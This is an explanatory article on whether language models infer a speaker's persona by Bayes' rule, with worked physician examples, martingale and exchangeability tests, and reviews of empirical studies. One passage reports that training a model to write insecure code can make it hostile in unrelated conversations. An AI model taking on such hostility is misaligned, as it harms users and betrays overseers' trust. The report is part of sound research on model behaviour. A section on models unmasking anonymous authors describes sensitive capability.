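# Do language models infer personas by Bayes' rule? The empirical tests

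## What does it mean to say that a persona is inferred?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. To write a reply, a program repeatedly runs the network, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The text the network receives at each step is its context. In a conversation, the context includes the user's messages, any instructions the developer placed at the top, and the model's own earlier replies.

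Developers build such systems in two stages. First they train the network to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a recipe, a court transcript or a forum argument. Then they train the base model further to behave as an assistant. This produces a post-trained model, the kind people use in ChatGPT or Claude.

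The output of either kind tends to have a recognisable character, such as a weary nurse or an over-polite shop assistant, whose knowledge and manner stay consistent from one sentence to the next. Researchers call that character a persona. On a common account of where it comes from, the model treats the context as evidence about who is speaking, assigns a probability to each candidate speaker, and writes what the more likely candidates would write. Bayes' rule specifies how those probabilities must change with new evidence, so the account is precise enough to be tested and shown to be false.

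### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

Most training text has no reliable label for its author, yet who the author is strongly affects what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but how they respond to each kind of situation stays constant. A predictor that has inferred this pattern from the first paragraph can predict the second more accurately.

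*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with a very small example, an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and the rest fitted only type O. Individual articles were mostly consistent with one author's beliefs, so the network had learned more than which propositions are common.

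A simple linear classifier also recovered the author type from the model's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy. This is probably close to the highest accuracy possible. If the two belief sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then one in sixteen type O authors will by chance open with five propositions from the same set. No reader could tell these authors from type A or type B authors, so an ideal reader would misclassify about 2% of articles.

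Real authors are less tidy than those in the encyclopedia example, and real models make more mistakes. Andreas gives a sample from a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in which the narrator says she had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then says in the next sentence that she ate it throughout her childhood, a contradiction that no coherent author would write. The encyclopedia example shows why training pushes a network towards guessing the author, but not how well any given model does it.

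### The mixture formula

Write *c* for the context, *w* for a possible next word and *z* for a persona. The account then comes down to one line:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c)\, P(w \mid z, c)$$

The probability of the next word is a weighted average over personas. Each persona contributes the probability that it would write that word next, weighted by its posterior, the probability that it is the speaker given everything in the context. Bayes' rule gives this weight as the persona's prior (its probability before any evidence) multiplied by its likelihood (the probability that it would have produced the observed text), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The persona is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains what is observed. The averages for all possible next words form the predictive distribution, which is the model's actual output.

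In a simple example, the writer of several messages is either a physician, with prior probability 0.2, or a layperson. A given clinical term appears in a physician's message with probability 0.6 and in a layperson's with probability 0.1, and the messages are independent of one another given the type of writer. If the first message contains the term, prior times likelihood is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the physician and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the layperson, so the posterior for the physician is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. If the second message also contains the term, the products are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the posterior rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9.

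| Messages so far, all with the term | Posterior for physician | Probability that the next message has the term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Each appearance of the term multiplies the odds of a physician by six, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1. The term's absence is also evidence. If the first message lacks it, the likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.9, and the posterior falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The right-hand column approaches 0.6 but never exceeds it, because physicians use the term in only six messages out of ten. A model that then predicted the term with probability 0.95 would be doing something other than inferring that it is dealing with a physician.

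An experimenter with access to the model's output probabilities sees only that right-hand column. They have to reconstruct the posterior, which requires assumptions about what each persona would say.

The formula alone also fits any behaviour, because the personas and weights can be chosen after the fact. For example, a single "persona" that does whatever the model does will satisfy the equation. *R$^2$A* (2026), which proposes a way of adapting personas to tasks, writes the same decomposition with an integral in place of the sum. It calls the decomposition functional, meaning that the network need not contain separate parts for choosing a persona and for acting it out. The formula rules anything out only if we also require the weights at every point of every conversation to follow by Bayes' rule from one fixed prior and one fixed set of likelihoods.

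### Where the idea came from

The Bayesian account was applied to tasks before it was applied to personas. If a context contains a few worked examples, such as names each followed by a nationality, a language model will often continue the pattern correctly, though nobody trained it on that exercise. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret it as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that each training document is generated from a hidden "concept", such as the usual structure of a Wikipedia biography, so a model has to infer the concept to predict the document well. At run time, the model infers the concept from the examples in the context, as it would from the opening of a document, and the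 formula above applies with concepts in place of personas.

The proof follows the logic of the physician example. On average, each example favours the true concept over a false one by some ratio. These ratios multiply, so the false concept's weight shrinks exponentially until the true one is in effect selected. This requires that the true concept be among those in the training data, and that each example provide more information about it than is lost through the unnatural joins between unrelated examples. The largest assumption is that the network has fitted its training distribution exactly. If it has, Bayesian behaviour follows almost by definition, since the correct predictions for text from a mixture of sources are averages over the posterior. The theorem does not establish whether a real network comes close enough to an exact fit for the result to hold.

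As a first step, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial data generated from five concepts. The networks predicted better as the number and length of the examples in the prompt grew. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, or when the examples came from concepts outside the training set. Both failures are what one would expect if the networks were selecting among concepts from their training data.

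A concept is not yet a character. The pseudonymous writer janus came much closer to describing characters in a 2022 essay on simulators, which compared the model to a law of physics and the characters in its output to things that move under that law. On this view, beliefs and wants belong to the characters, or simulacra, and asking what the model believes or wants is a mistake, as it would be with gravity. Andreas made a similar point later that year with an unfinished sentence about the best evidence concerning rutabagas. If the next word drawn happens to be "sentient", everything after it has to suit an author who thinks rutabagas are sentient, even though no such author existed before the draw.

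*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this into the picture that many people now have in mind. It argues that a dialogue system maintains a distribution over characters and refines it as the conversation goes on, rather than settling on a role in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the system to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then asks what it was. If the system generates that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its previous answers equally well. This is a simple case of Bayes' rule, since each answer gives an object a likelihood of one or zero and leaves the relative odds of the remaining objects unchanged. The paper offers a vocabulary for describing behaviour, chiefly that of base models, and takes no stance on whether the model represents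 the characters internally.

### Anthropic's persona selection model

In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the fullest version of this account as applied to assistants, an essay by three of its researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). *The Persona Selection Model* argues that a base model learns to simulate many personas, that post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", and that this character's traits explain much of what users see. The essay does not present the underlying ideas as original.

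Marks and colleagues use explicitly Bayesian vocabulary. They describe a distribution over personas and treat training episodes as evidence that makes some hypotheses about the Assistant more probable and others less. They call the result a posterior, which is then conditioned further on the context of a particular conversation. They use this reasoning to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, by asking what sort of person would slip vulnerabilities into someone's program. The hostility does not spread if the training prompts openly request insecure code. A decent programmer would then be about as likely to write the code as a malicious one, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

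Marks and colleagues, however, assign no values to a prior or a likelihood, and do not check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They also discuss a stricter thesis, that post-training simply is conditioning in the sense used in probability theory. They judge it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, in part because some of an assistant's preferences affect text outside the assistant's own turns. The mixture formula describes updating within a conversation, while the network's weights stay fixed, more directly than it describes updating during training, which changes the weights.

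In a short companion page, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the model captures an important part of assistant behaviour. It is less confident that the model is complete, since post-training might also instil goals that belong to no persona. It is also unsure whether the model will still hold after longer and heavier post-training.

It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against the claim that a model infers a persona. When an assistant asserts that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limited ability to portray its character, much as a novelist who is bad at arithmetic will write characters who are bad at arithmetic. They may well be right, but one could defend any model whose probabilities break Bayes' rule in the same way, by saying that it was inferring a persona badly. This defence makes sense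 only if someone specifies beforehand how bad the inference can get before it no longer counts as inference.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The model infers a persona" can mean at least three things.

1. The behavioural claim: a model's output shifts with the context roughly as it would if something had worked out who was speaking.
2. The coherence claim: the model's probabilities fit together as the prior, likelihoods and posterior of a single Bayesian reader.
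3. The mechanistic claim: the network computes weights for candidate personas in its internal activations, revises them by Bayes' rule and uses them to produce its predictions.

The behavioural claim is the easiest to support and the least informative. Suppose a model gives the clinical term a probability of 0.20 at the start, 0.55 after one appearance and 0.55 after two. The final probability is right, and most observers would say that the model had recognised a physician. But the whole change came after the first message, which no reader with the stated prior and likelihoods could justify. Real models show signs of similar problems. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year in which language models violated the martingale property, a condition on successive predictions that a Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. The networks of Xie and colleagues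 changed in accuracy by 10 to 40% when only the order of the examples changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because order can matter somewhat even to an exact Bayesian reader of their artificial data, but it hardly suggests that the networks were applying Bayes' rule exactly.

Coherent numbers would not show that the network had inferred a physician. Clinical terms tend to recur within a document. A network that had learned how often they recur, but nothing about physicians, could output 0.20, 0.40 and 0.55 and pass every consistency test on that sequence. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to check whether the network also predicts other things that physicians do, or look inside it.

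Andreas reviews a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single neuron whose activation predicted whether a film review was favourable with 92% accuracy. When they fixed the neuron at one extreme or the other, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly. So the network represented something about the author, and that representation affected the text. But this doesn't show that the neuron's value is a posterior probability. A posterior probability has to change by the amount that each new sentence warrants, and the neuron's value could change by very different amounts while still controlling the tone of every review.

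## What must a Bayesian reader of a conversation do?

How much a message should change a reader's beliefs depends on how probable the message is under each persona. We can work out the rules from the physician example, with its prior of 0.2 and its rates of 0.6 and 0.1 for the clinical term.

### Log odds add

Each message with the term multiplies the odds of a physician, initially 1 to 4, by 6, and each message without it multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For two personas $z_1$ and $z_2$ and messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are independent given the writer,

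$$\log \frac{P(z_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(z_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log \frac{P(z_1)}{P(z_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid z_1)}{P(x_i \mid z_2)}$$

In natural logarithms, the reader starts at −1.39, adds 1.79 for every message with the term and subtracts 0.81 for every message without it.

Each message with the term adds the same 1.79 to the log odds, but the posterior probability rises by 0.4 after the first and by only 0.08 after the third. An experimenter who looked only at changes in probability might think that this reader was responding less and less to evidence.

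The simple sum is also valid only if the messages are independent given the writer. If a user pastes the same message twice, and both kinds of writer are equally likely to do that, the second copy has a likelihood ratio of one and adds no evidence. In general, each message's likelihood must be conditioned on the earlier messages as well as the persona. People often repeat themselves, so counting clinical terms will usually overstate the evidence.

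### The expected posterior equals the prior

Before the first message arrives, the reader expects the term with probability 0.2, which happens to be the same number as the prior for a physician. The two possible posteriors, 0.6 with the term and 0.1 without it, therefore average 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, exactly where the reader began. This holds for any persona $z$ and any message $x$:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(z \mid x) = \sum_x P(z, x) = P(z)$$

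A Bayesian reader must expect their confidence after the next message to equal, on average, their confidence now. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives this from the law of iterated expectations. If a reader expects the next message, on average, to raise their confidence that the speaker is a physician, they should already be more confident.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this condition into a test. They measure a model's belief about a question before and after it reasons, and regress the change on the initial belief across many questions. For a Bayesian reasoner, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that higher initial beliefs tend to go with larger upward changes. They call this pattern belief entrenchment.

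However, the formula takes the average using the reader's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose 60% of the writers are actually physicians. The term then appears in 40% of first messages, and the reader's posterior averages 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, well above the prior of 0.2. The reader has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to a wrong prior. So when beliefs drift on real data, we can't tell from the drift alone whether the prior or the updating is wrong.

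### Order and position

One message with the term and one without give a posterior of 0.4 in either order. The probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.4 if the term comes first, and from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.4 if it comes second. The messages are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order. The reader gives "term, then no term" a probability of 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and "no term, then term" a probability of 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. An experimenter can check exchangeability from the output probabilities without mentioning physicians.

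Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which means that, given the messages so far, the next message and every later one have the same predicted distribution. After one message with the term, the reader assigns a probability of 0.40 to the next message containing it. To forecast the message after that, the reader averages over whether the next one contains the term. The forecast will be 0.55 if it does and 0.30 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.40. The two forecasts agree because the reader believes both messages come from one writer who uses the term at a fixed rate.

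Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the property with a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to make up the missing 50. The invented results add no information about the drug, so on average they should not change the model's forecast for any remaining patient. If they do, the model has changed its predictions in response to its own output, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

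The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) state in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it has the martingale property and is also stationary, meaning its statistics are the same wherever one starts counting. Their example of a rule with only the martingale property is exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight than old ones. For the clinical term, a smoothing forecaster might start at a probability of 0.20 and, after each message, move a quarter of the way towards 1 if the term appeared or towards 0 if it did not.

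| Messages so far | Bayesian reader's forecast of the term | Smoothing forecaster's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Term | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No term | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Term, term | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Term, no term | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No term, term | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Term, term, term | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The smoothing forecaster passes every martingale test, since its forecast of 0.20 rises to 0.40 with probability 0.2 and falls to 0.15 with probability 0.8, which averages out to 0.20. It also agrees with the Bayesian reader in the first five rows. But it fails the order test, and after a long enough run of terms its forecast would approach 1, whereas the reader's would never exceed 0.6. Passing a martingale test therefore doesn't establish that a forecaster is a Bayesian reader, though for exchangeable data, failing one is evidence that it isn't.

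A sequence with the martingale property becomes exchangeable in the limit, but that may not help much in practice. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) gives a sequence that converges to an exchangeable one but, no matter how far along you look, has covariances that no exchangeable sequence could have.

### De Finetti's theorem

A mixture of fixed writers produces exchangeable messages. De Finetti's theorem supplies the converse. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable then, under mild conditions, there is a latent variable $\theta$ with a unique prior $\pi$ such that the items are independent and identically distributed given $\theta$:

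$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)\, \pi(d\theta) \quad \text{for every } n$$

In the physician example, $\theta$ is the long-run rate of the clinical term, and the prior puts probability 0.2 on a rate of 0.6 and probability 0.8 on a rate of 0.1.

De Finetti's theorem lets an experimenter call a model's predictions Bayesian without knowing how the model computes them. If the predictions are exchangeable, they are identical to those of a reader who starts from some prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses this result to connect training a network to predict the next item with inference about the process that generated the data.

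The theorem requires exchangeability for sequences of every length. Suppose a writer uses the term in exactly one of two messages, with either order equally likely. The pair is exchangeable, but if the term appears in the first message, it cannot appear in the second. No mixture of fixed rates can produce this pattern, because under a mixture one appearance never makes another less likely.

Nor does the theorem identify $\theta$ with a persona, since a well-read patient might use the term as often as a physician does.

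An observer cannot infer the posterior from the next forecast alone either. After one message with the term, the reader puts 0.6 on a physician and forecasts the term with probability 0.40. Someone certain that the writer's rate was 0.4 would make the same forecast. But seeing the term again would raise the reader's forecast to 0.55, so the reader gives the term a probability of 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 of appearing in both of the next two messages, while the other person gives it 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

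This is why Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use long continuations. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of ones and zeros, each with a randomly chosen rate of ones. They then gave it 32 digits, had it generate many long continuations and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The spread of these shares estimates the network's posterior, and it closely matched the exact answer. On another task, with prompts unlike the training data, the recovered posterior matched neither of two reference answers. They could not tell whether the network had departed from both or its output had failed to meet the theorem's conditions. They suggest applying the method to a network trained on a mixture of behavioural personas, but do not know whether it transfers to large language models.

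### What holds by construction

Some consistency conditions hold for every language model, however badly it predicts. A model's next-word probabilities multiply together to give a probability for every possible text. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this to infinite sequences, showing that any set of next-step predictions fixes exactly one joint distribution. Berti and colleagues therefore consider a forecaster Bayesian if they choose such predictions directly, whatever the predictions are.

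Let $E$ be a fixed later event, such as the tenth message containing the clinical term. With $c$ for the context and $w$ for the next word, the joint distribution guarantees that

$$P(E \mid c) = \sum_w P(w \mid c)\, P(E \mid c, w)$$

An experimenter could estimate the left-hand side by letting the model write many continuations and counting how often $E$ happens. They could then let the model write one more message and estimate the probability again. On average, the estimate will not change, apart from sampling noise. The smoothing forecaster and a network with random weights would both pass this test, so passing it is no evidence that a model infers anything.

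The guarantee holds only for samples drawn from unaltered probabilities. If the experimenter always chose the more likely outcome in the physician example, no message would contain the term, and the reader's forecast would fall from 0.20 to 0.15 to 0.12. Developers often sharpen a model's probabilities before sampling, and the sampling procedure would cause the resulting drift.

A consistency test on a model's own output can fail only if it compares quantities that the joint distribution allows to differ. Forecasts for different positions can differ, as when a model gives the same term a probability of 0.2 in the second message and 0.5 in the tenth, and so can forecasts after the same messages in different orders. Differently worded questions are also separate texts with separate probabilities, so a model might answer "yes" with probability 0.9 when asked whether the writer is a physician,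 yet forecast clinical terms as if the writer were probably a layperson. The test by He and colleagues can fail for a similar reason. A second model judges how confident the first one sounds at the start and end of its reasoning, and that score is not the first model's forecast of any fixed event.

### Why real conversations are not exchangeable

The order and position tests are fair only if the order of the evidence carries no information, but in a conversation order usually matters. "Yes, twice a day" means little until someone has asked a question. A parent may take over the keyboard from a child. A user who writes "I'm a doctor" and then "sorry, a doctoral student" has made a correction, and swapping the two messages would change what the reader should believe. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reorderings that preserve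 the task from those that change its meaning, and only the first kind can expose an inconsistency.

They argue that even for the first kind, the useful question is how much the order effect reduces predictive accuracy. After "no term, then term", the smoothing forecaster gives 0.36 where the Bayesian reader gives 0.30. If the reader's probabilities are right, the forecaster loses about 0.013 bits on the next message, compared with a full bit for predicting one fair coin toss. This loss is a sensible measure of how well a model predicts, and it shows how large the inconsistency is, but the forecaster's two answers are still inconsistent with a single fixed writer.

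When each reply depends only on the turn before, a weaker symmetry can hold. A sequence is Markov exchangeable if its probability depends only on its first item and on how many times each kind of item follows each other kind. Write T for a message with the term and N for one without. TTNT and TNTT both start with T and both contain one step from T to T, one from T to N and one from N to T, so they must have the same probability. TTTN contains different steps, so its probability may differ. Aswadi and colleagues explain that a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman can then be used in place of de Finetti's, provided that every kind of item keeps recurring. The latent variable becomes a table of probabilities for moving from one kind of turn to the next.

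The speaker may also change. Suppose several people share an account, and before each new message there is a one-in-four chance that a new writer takes over, drawn at random from the same population. Between messages, the reader must therefore replace a posterior of $p$ with $0.75p + 0.25 \times 0.2$.

If only the first message contains the term, the posterior probability that the writer is a physician rises to 0.6, drops to 0.5 because the writer may have changed, and falls to 0.31 after the second message. If only the second message contains the term, the probability falls to 0.1, rises to 0.125 because the writer may have changed, and then rises to 0.46. The later message correctly counts for more because the earlier one may have come from someone else. *State-Observation Sampling and the Econometrics of Learning Models* (2011) gives the general rule for a hidden state that changes over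 time, in which the agent allows for a possible change of state before updating on each new signal.

This reader also violates the martingale property, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout. After one message with the term, the forecast is 0.35 for the next message and 0.31 for the one after, and it approaches 0.20 for messages far in the future. The possibility of a switch does not explain every order effect. With two messages, this reader always gives more weight to the later one, so a model that gave more weight to the first would need another explanation.

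Falck and colleagues allow for something similar in language models, which might at any point stop treating the text as a list of independent data and start treating it as a dialogue, for example. Even if the chance of this were only 1% at each item, the chance of it happening at least once in 50 items would be 39%. They therefore test the martingale property only over fairly short continuations.

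### Can any behaviour be made to look Bayesian?

Each allowance of this kind makes the Bayesian account harder to refute. Economists face the same problem when they can observe people's choices but not the information behind them. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) shows that, in its setting, any choices that can be explained by a changing state of the world can also be explained by a fixed one, and concludes that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable" from such data.

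The physician example's prior and likelihoods ruled out the forecasts 0.20, 0.55 and 0.55, but a different set of personas makes them consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose 36% of writers use the term in 55% of their messages and the other 64% never use it. The first forecast is then 0.36 × 0.55, or about 0.20. Once the term appears, the second group is ruled out, so every later forecast is 0.55.

Bayes' rule is even harder to test when an experimenter can observe only posteriors. Liang notes that any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior could have come from some signal. Without the likelihoods, the size of an update doesn't show whether it was correct. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36, a reader who shifts only half as far in log odds as Bayes' rule requires reaches the same posterior as a correct reader with the same prior given evidence with a ratio of 6. *Identifying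 Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) makes the general point that data on posterior odds can fit both Bayesian updating and rules that overweight the prior.

The solution is to fix some of these quantities independently. *Revealed Information* (2024) assumes that a decision maker's prior and utility function are known, and characterises which patterns of choice some information could explain. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) does the same for sequences of choices with known payoffs.

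Experimenters who study language models can go further because they control the text. They can tell the model that a layperson is writing and measure the probability it assigns to the clinical term. If that probability is 0.1, the explanation above fails, because it requires a group of writers who never use the term. Experimenters can also estimate the prior from a context with no evidence. Once the prior and both likelihoods are fixed, Bayes' rule determines the posterior after each message.

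The label is the weak point because a model told that "the writer is a physician" may produce a more stereotyped physician than it would infer from unlabelled messages. A mismatch might then come from the label's wording rather than from how the model updates.

Predicting new conditions requires no labels. After a single message without the term, the forecast is 0.15 with the original personas and 0.11 with the rescued ones, so one more measurement would distinguish them. But the experimenter needs enough new conditions. A reader with two personas has three adjustable numbers, the prior and the two rates. Three numbers also determine any exchangeable forecast over three messages, namely the probabilities that the term appears in one, two and three messages in a row. The experimenter can therefore nearly always find two personas that fit three messages, and needs at least a fourth message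 to test them.

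## Do beliefs about a speaker move by the right amount?

Given a prior and likelihoods, Bayes' rule determines how far each message should move a reader's belief about the writer. To test whether a language model follows the rule, an experimenter has to measure its belief before and after the message. The four main ways of measuring it can give different results for the same model and text.

### Four ways to measure a distribution over speakers

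The easiest method uses the probability of a name or label as the probability of the persona. After a message with the clinical term, the experimenter adds "I work as a" and measures the probability of "doctor" as the next word. The two probabilities are rarely equal. If the posterior for a physician is 0.6, but physicians complete that sentence with "doctor" only half the time and laypeople never do, the word's probability will be 0.3.

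The change in the log odds of "doctor" against "teacher" after a message is a safer measure of the model's belief about the speaker than the log odds themselves. If physicians call themselves "doctor" half the time both before and after the message, that factor cancels when the experimenter subtracts one log odds from the other. It doesn't cancel if the message also changes how the writer would describe themselves. A very formal message, for example, might make "physician" more likely than "doctor".

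The second method is to name each candidate persona in the prompt in turn and measure the probability the model gives the text. This gives likelihoods but no prior, and the risk of a stereotyped persona remains. Researchers use similar methods to identify anonymous authors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a Bayesian version by Hu and colleagues that used Meta's Llama 3 70B to choose among ten candidate authors of film reviews and blogs, with about 85% accuracy. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's log-probabilities to score how well the style of one text carries over to another, and reports that larger models did this better. So models' likelihoods contain a good deal of information about authors. But the researchers' own procedure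 turns the scores into a decision about authorship, so a good result doesn't show that the model itself updates correctly.

The experimenter can also sample many continuations, as Aswadi and colleagues did with digits, and count how many read like a physician's. This needs no label in the prompt, but the continuations have to be long enough to classify. After one message with the term, 60% of continuations should come from a physician, but only 40% of all continuations will use the term in the next message. If each continuation runs to ten messages and the experimenter counts those with at least four uses of the term, the share rises to 57%. But in longer continuations, more of the context is the model's own writing, which may change its predictions.

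The last method is to ask the model how likely it is that the writer is a physician. This assumes that a model can report the distribution behind its predictions. In a post-trained model, the answer also comes from the assistant persona, and training partly shapes how that persona expresses confidence.

The probabilities a model states depend heavily on how and where the experimenter asks for them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. They checked whether a bettor could combine bets at those odds into a guaranteed profit, which is possible exactly when the stated probabilities break the laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed such a profit for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked all the questions in one chat,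 Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers allowed it in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one. A prior and a posterior from separate chats may therefore be inconsistent even if the model can keep its answers consistent when it sees them together.

The measured error also depends on how the question is worded. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared the posteriors that models stated with those Bayes' rule gives from the same models' stated priors and likelihoods. For GPT-4o mini, the typical gap was about 20 percentage points when the model was asked for a percentage, and 42 when it was asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true.

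### What models report about real authors

Recent models can infer a lot about a writer from one text, but most studies record only the model's best guess. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single texts, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference.

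They also asked for a confidence level with each answer. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, but 27% of its answers were right. In the quarter of cases where its confidence was 25% or higher, 87% of its answers were right, which implies that only about 7% of the rest were. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but was too low on average. However, one name with one confidence level does not show how the model divides the remaining probability among other people, so we cannot calculate the log odds between two candidates. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) has the same limitation, because it asked another recent model, Kimi K2.6, to choose one option per demographic category for each of 7,481 conversations.

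In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short answers about happiness to the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. When Lee asked for percentages across the three writers, Claude Fable 5's top choice was right 99% of the time, but it assigned the true writer a probability of only 58.8% on average. DeepSeek V4 assigned the true writer 25.0%, less than the third that a uniform guess would give.

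Lee's data can't establish that Fable 5 is underconfident, because the sessions reused the same three texts. When the texts repeat, a reader who considers a match 59% likely and always gives the same answer will be right every time or wrong every time. Testing whether 59% is too low would require many different writers.

Fable 5's accuracy also depended heavily on the options it was given. It matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but when Lee removed the list of writers and asked for an age, only 26% of its estimates were close enough to count as correct. When Lee added that the answers came from a college biology final, Fable 5's overall matching accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. The drop is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. The three ages were fixed, so the new information could only affect how a writer of each age would be expected to write. An exam gives a teenager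 a reason to write formally, so the formal tone should have become weaker evidence of an older writer.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) comes closer to testing the size of an update. It gives language models an experiment previously run on humans, in which participants judge a person in a scenario about a pilot, and compares the models' stated posteriors with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. It reports that GPT-4o and Claude, like the humans, were accurate overall, though with statistically significant deviations. However, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 1 for the other hypothesis from any prior above zero, so a model can pass by being certain, and these cases don't test how far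 its beliefs move when the evidence leaves some doubt.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that base models assign to words instead of asking the models direct questions. In one item, the context begins with a remark about literary styles, and the candidates are five writers, including Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The test gets three quantities from separate runs of the model.

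1. The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is".
2. The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading".
3. The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is".

For candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$, evidence $x$ and preceding conversation $h$, the update that the model's own likelihoods imply is

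$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1, h)}{P(x \mid c_2, h)}$$

and the update it actually makes is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x, h)}{P(c_2 \mid x, h)} - \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid h)}{P(c_2 \mid h)}$$

If "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, the odds of Austen against Shakespeare should rise fourfold when the phrase appears. If they only double, the expected update is 1.39 in natural log units and the observed update is 0.69.

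The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two updates over the whole dataset. GPT-4o wrote the items, which cover ten categories. Each category has at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, giving 6,460 comparisons per model in total. Within a category, every candidate's name has the same number of tokens, so no name is less probable just because it is longer.

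Imran and colleagues tested five families of base models and report these results for a smaller and a larger model from each. The slope comes from the line that best fits observed updates plotted against expected updates. A consistent Bayesian reader would score 1 on both measures.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Updates in the right direction | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.477 | 0.351 |
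| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 63.7% | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 73.7% | 0.681 | 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 70.4% | 0.594 | 0.295 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 74.3% | 0.688 | 0.352 |
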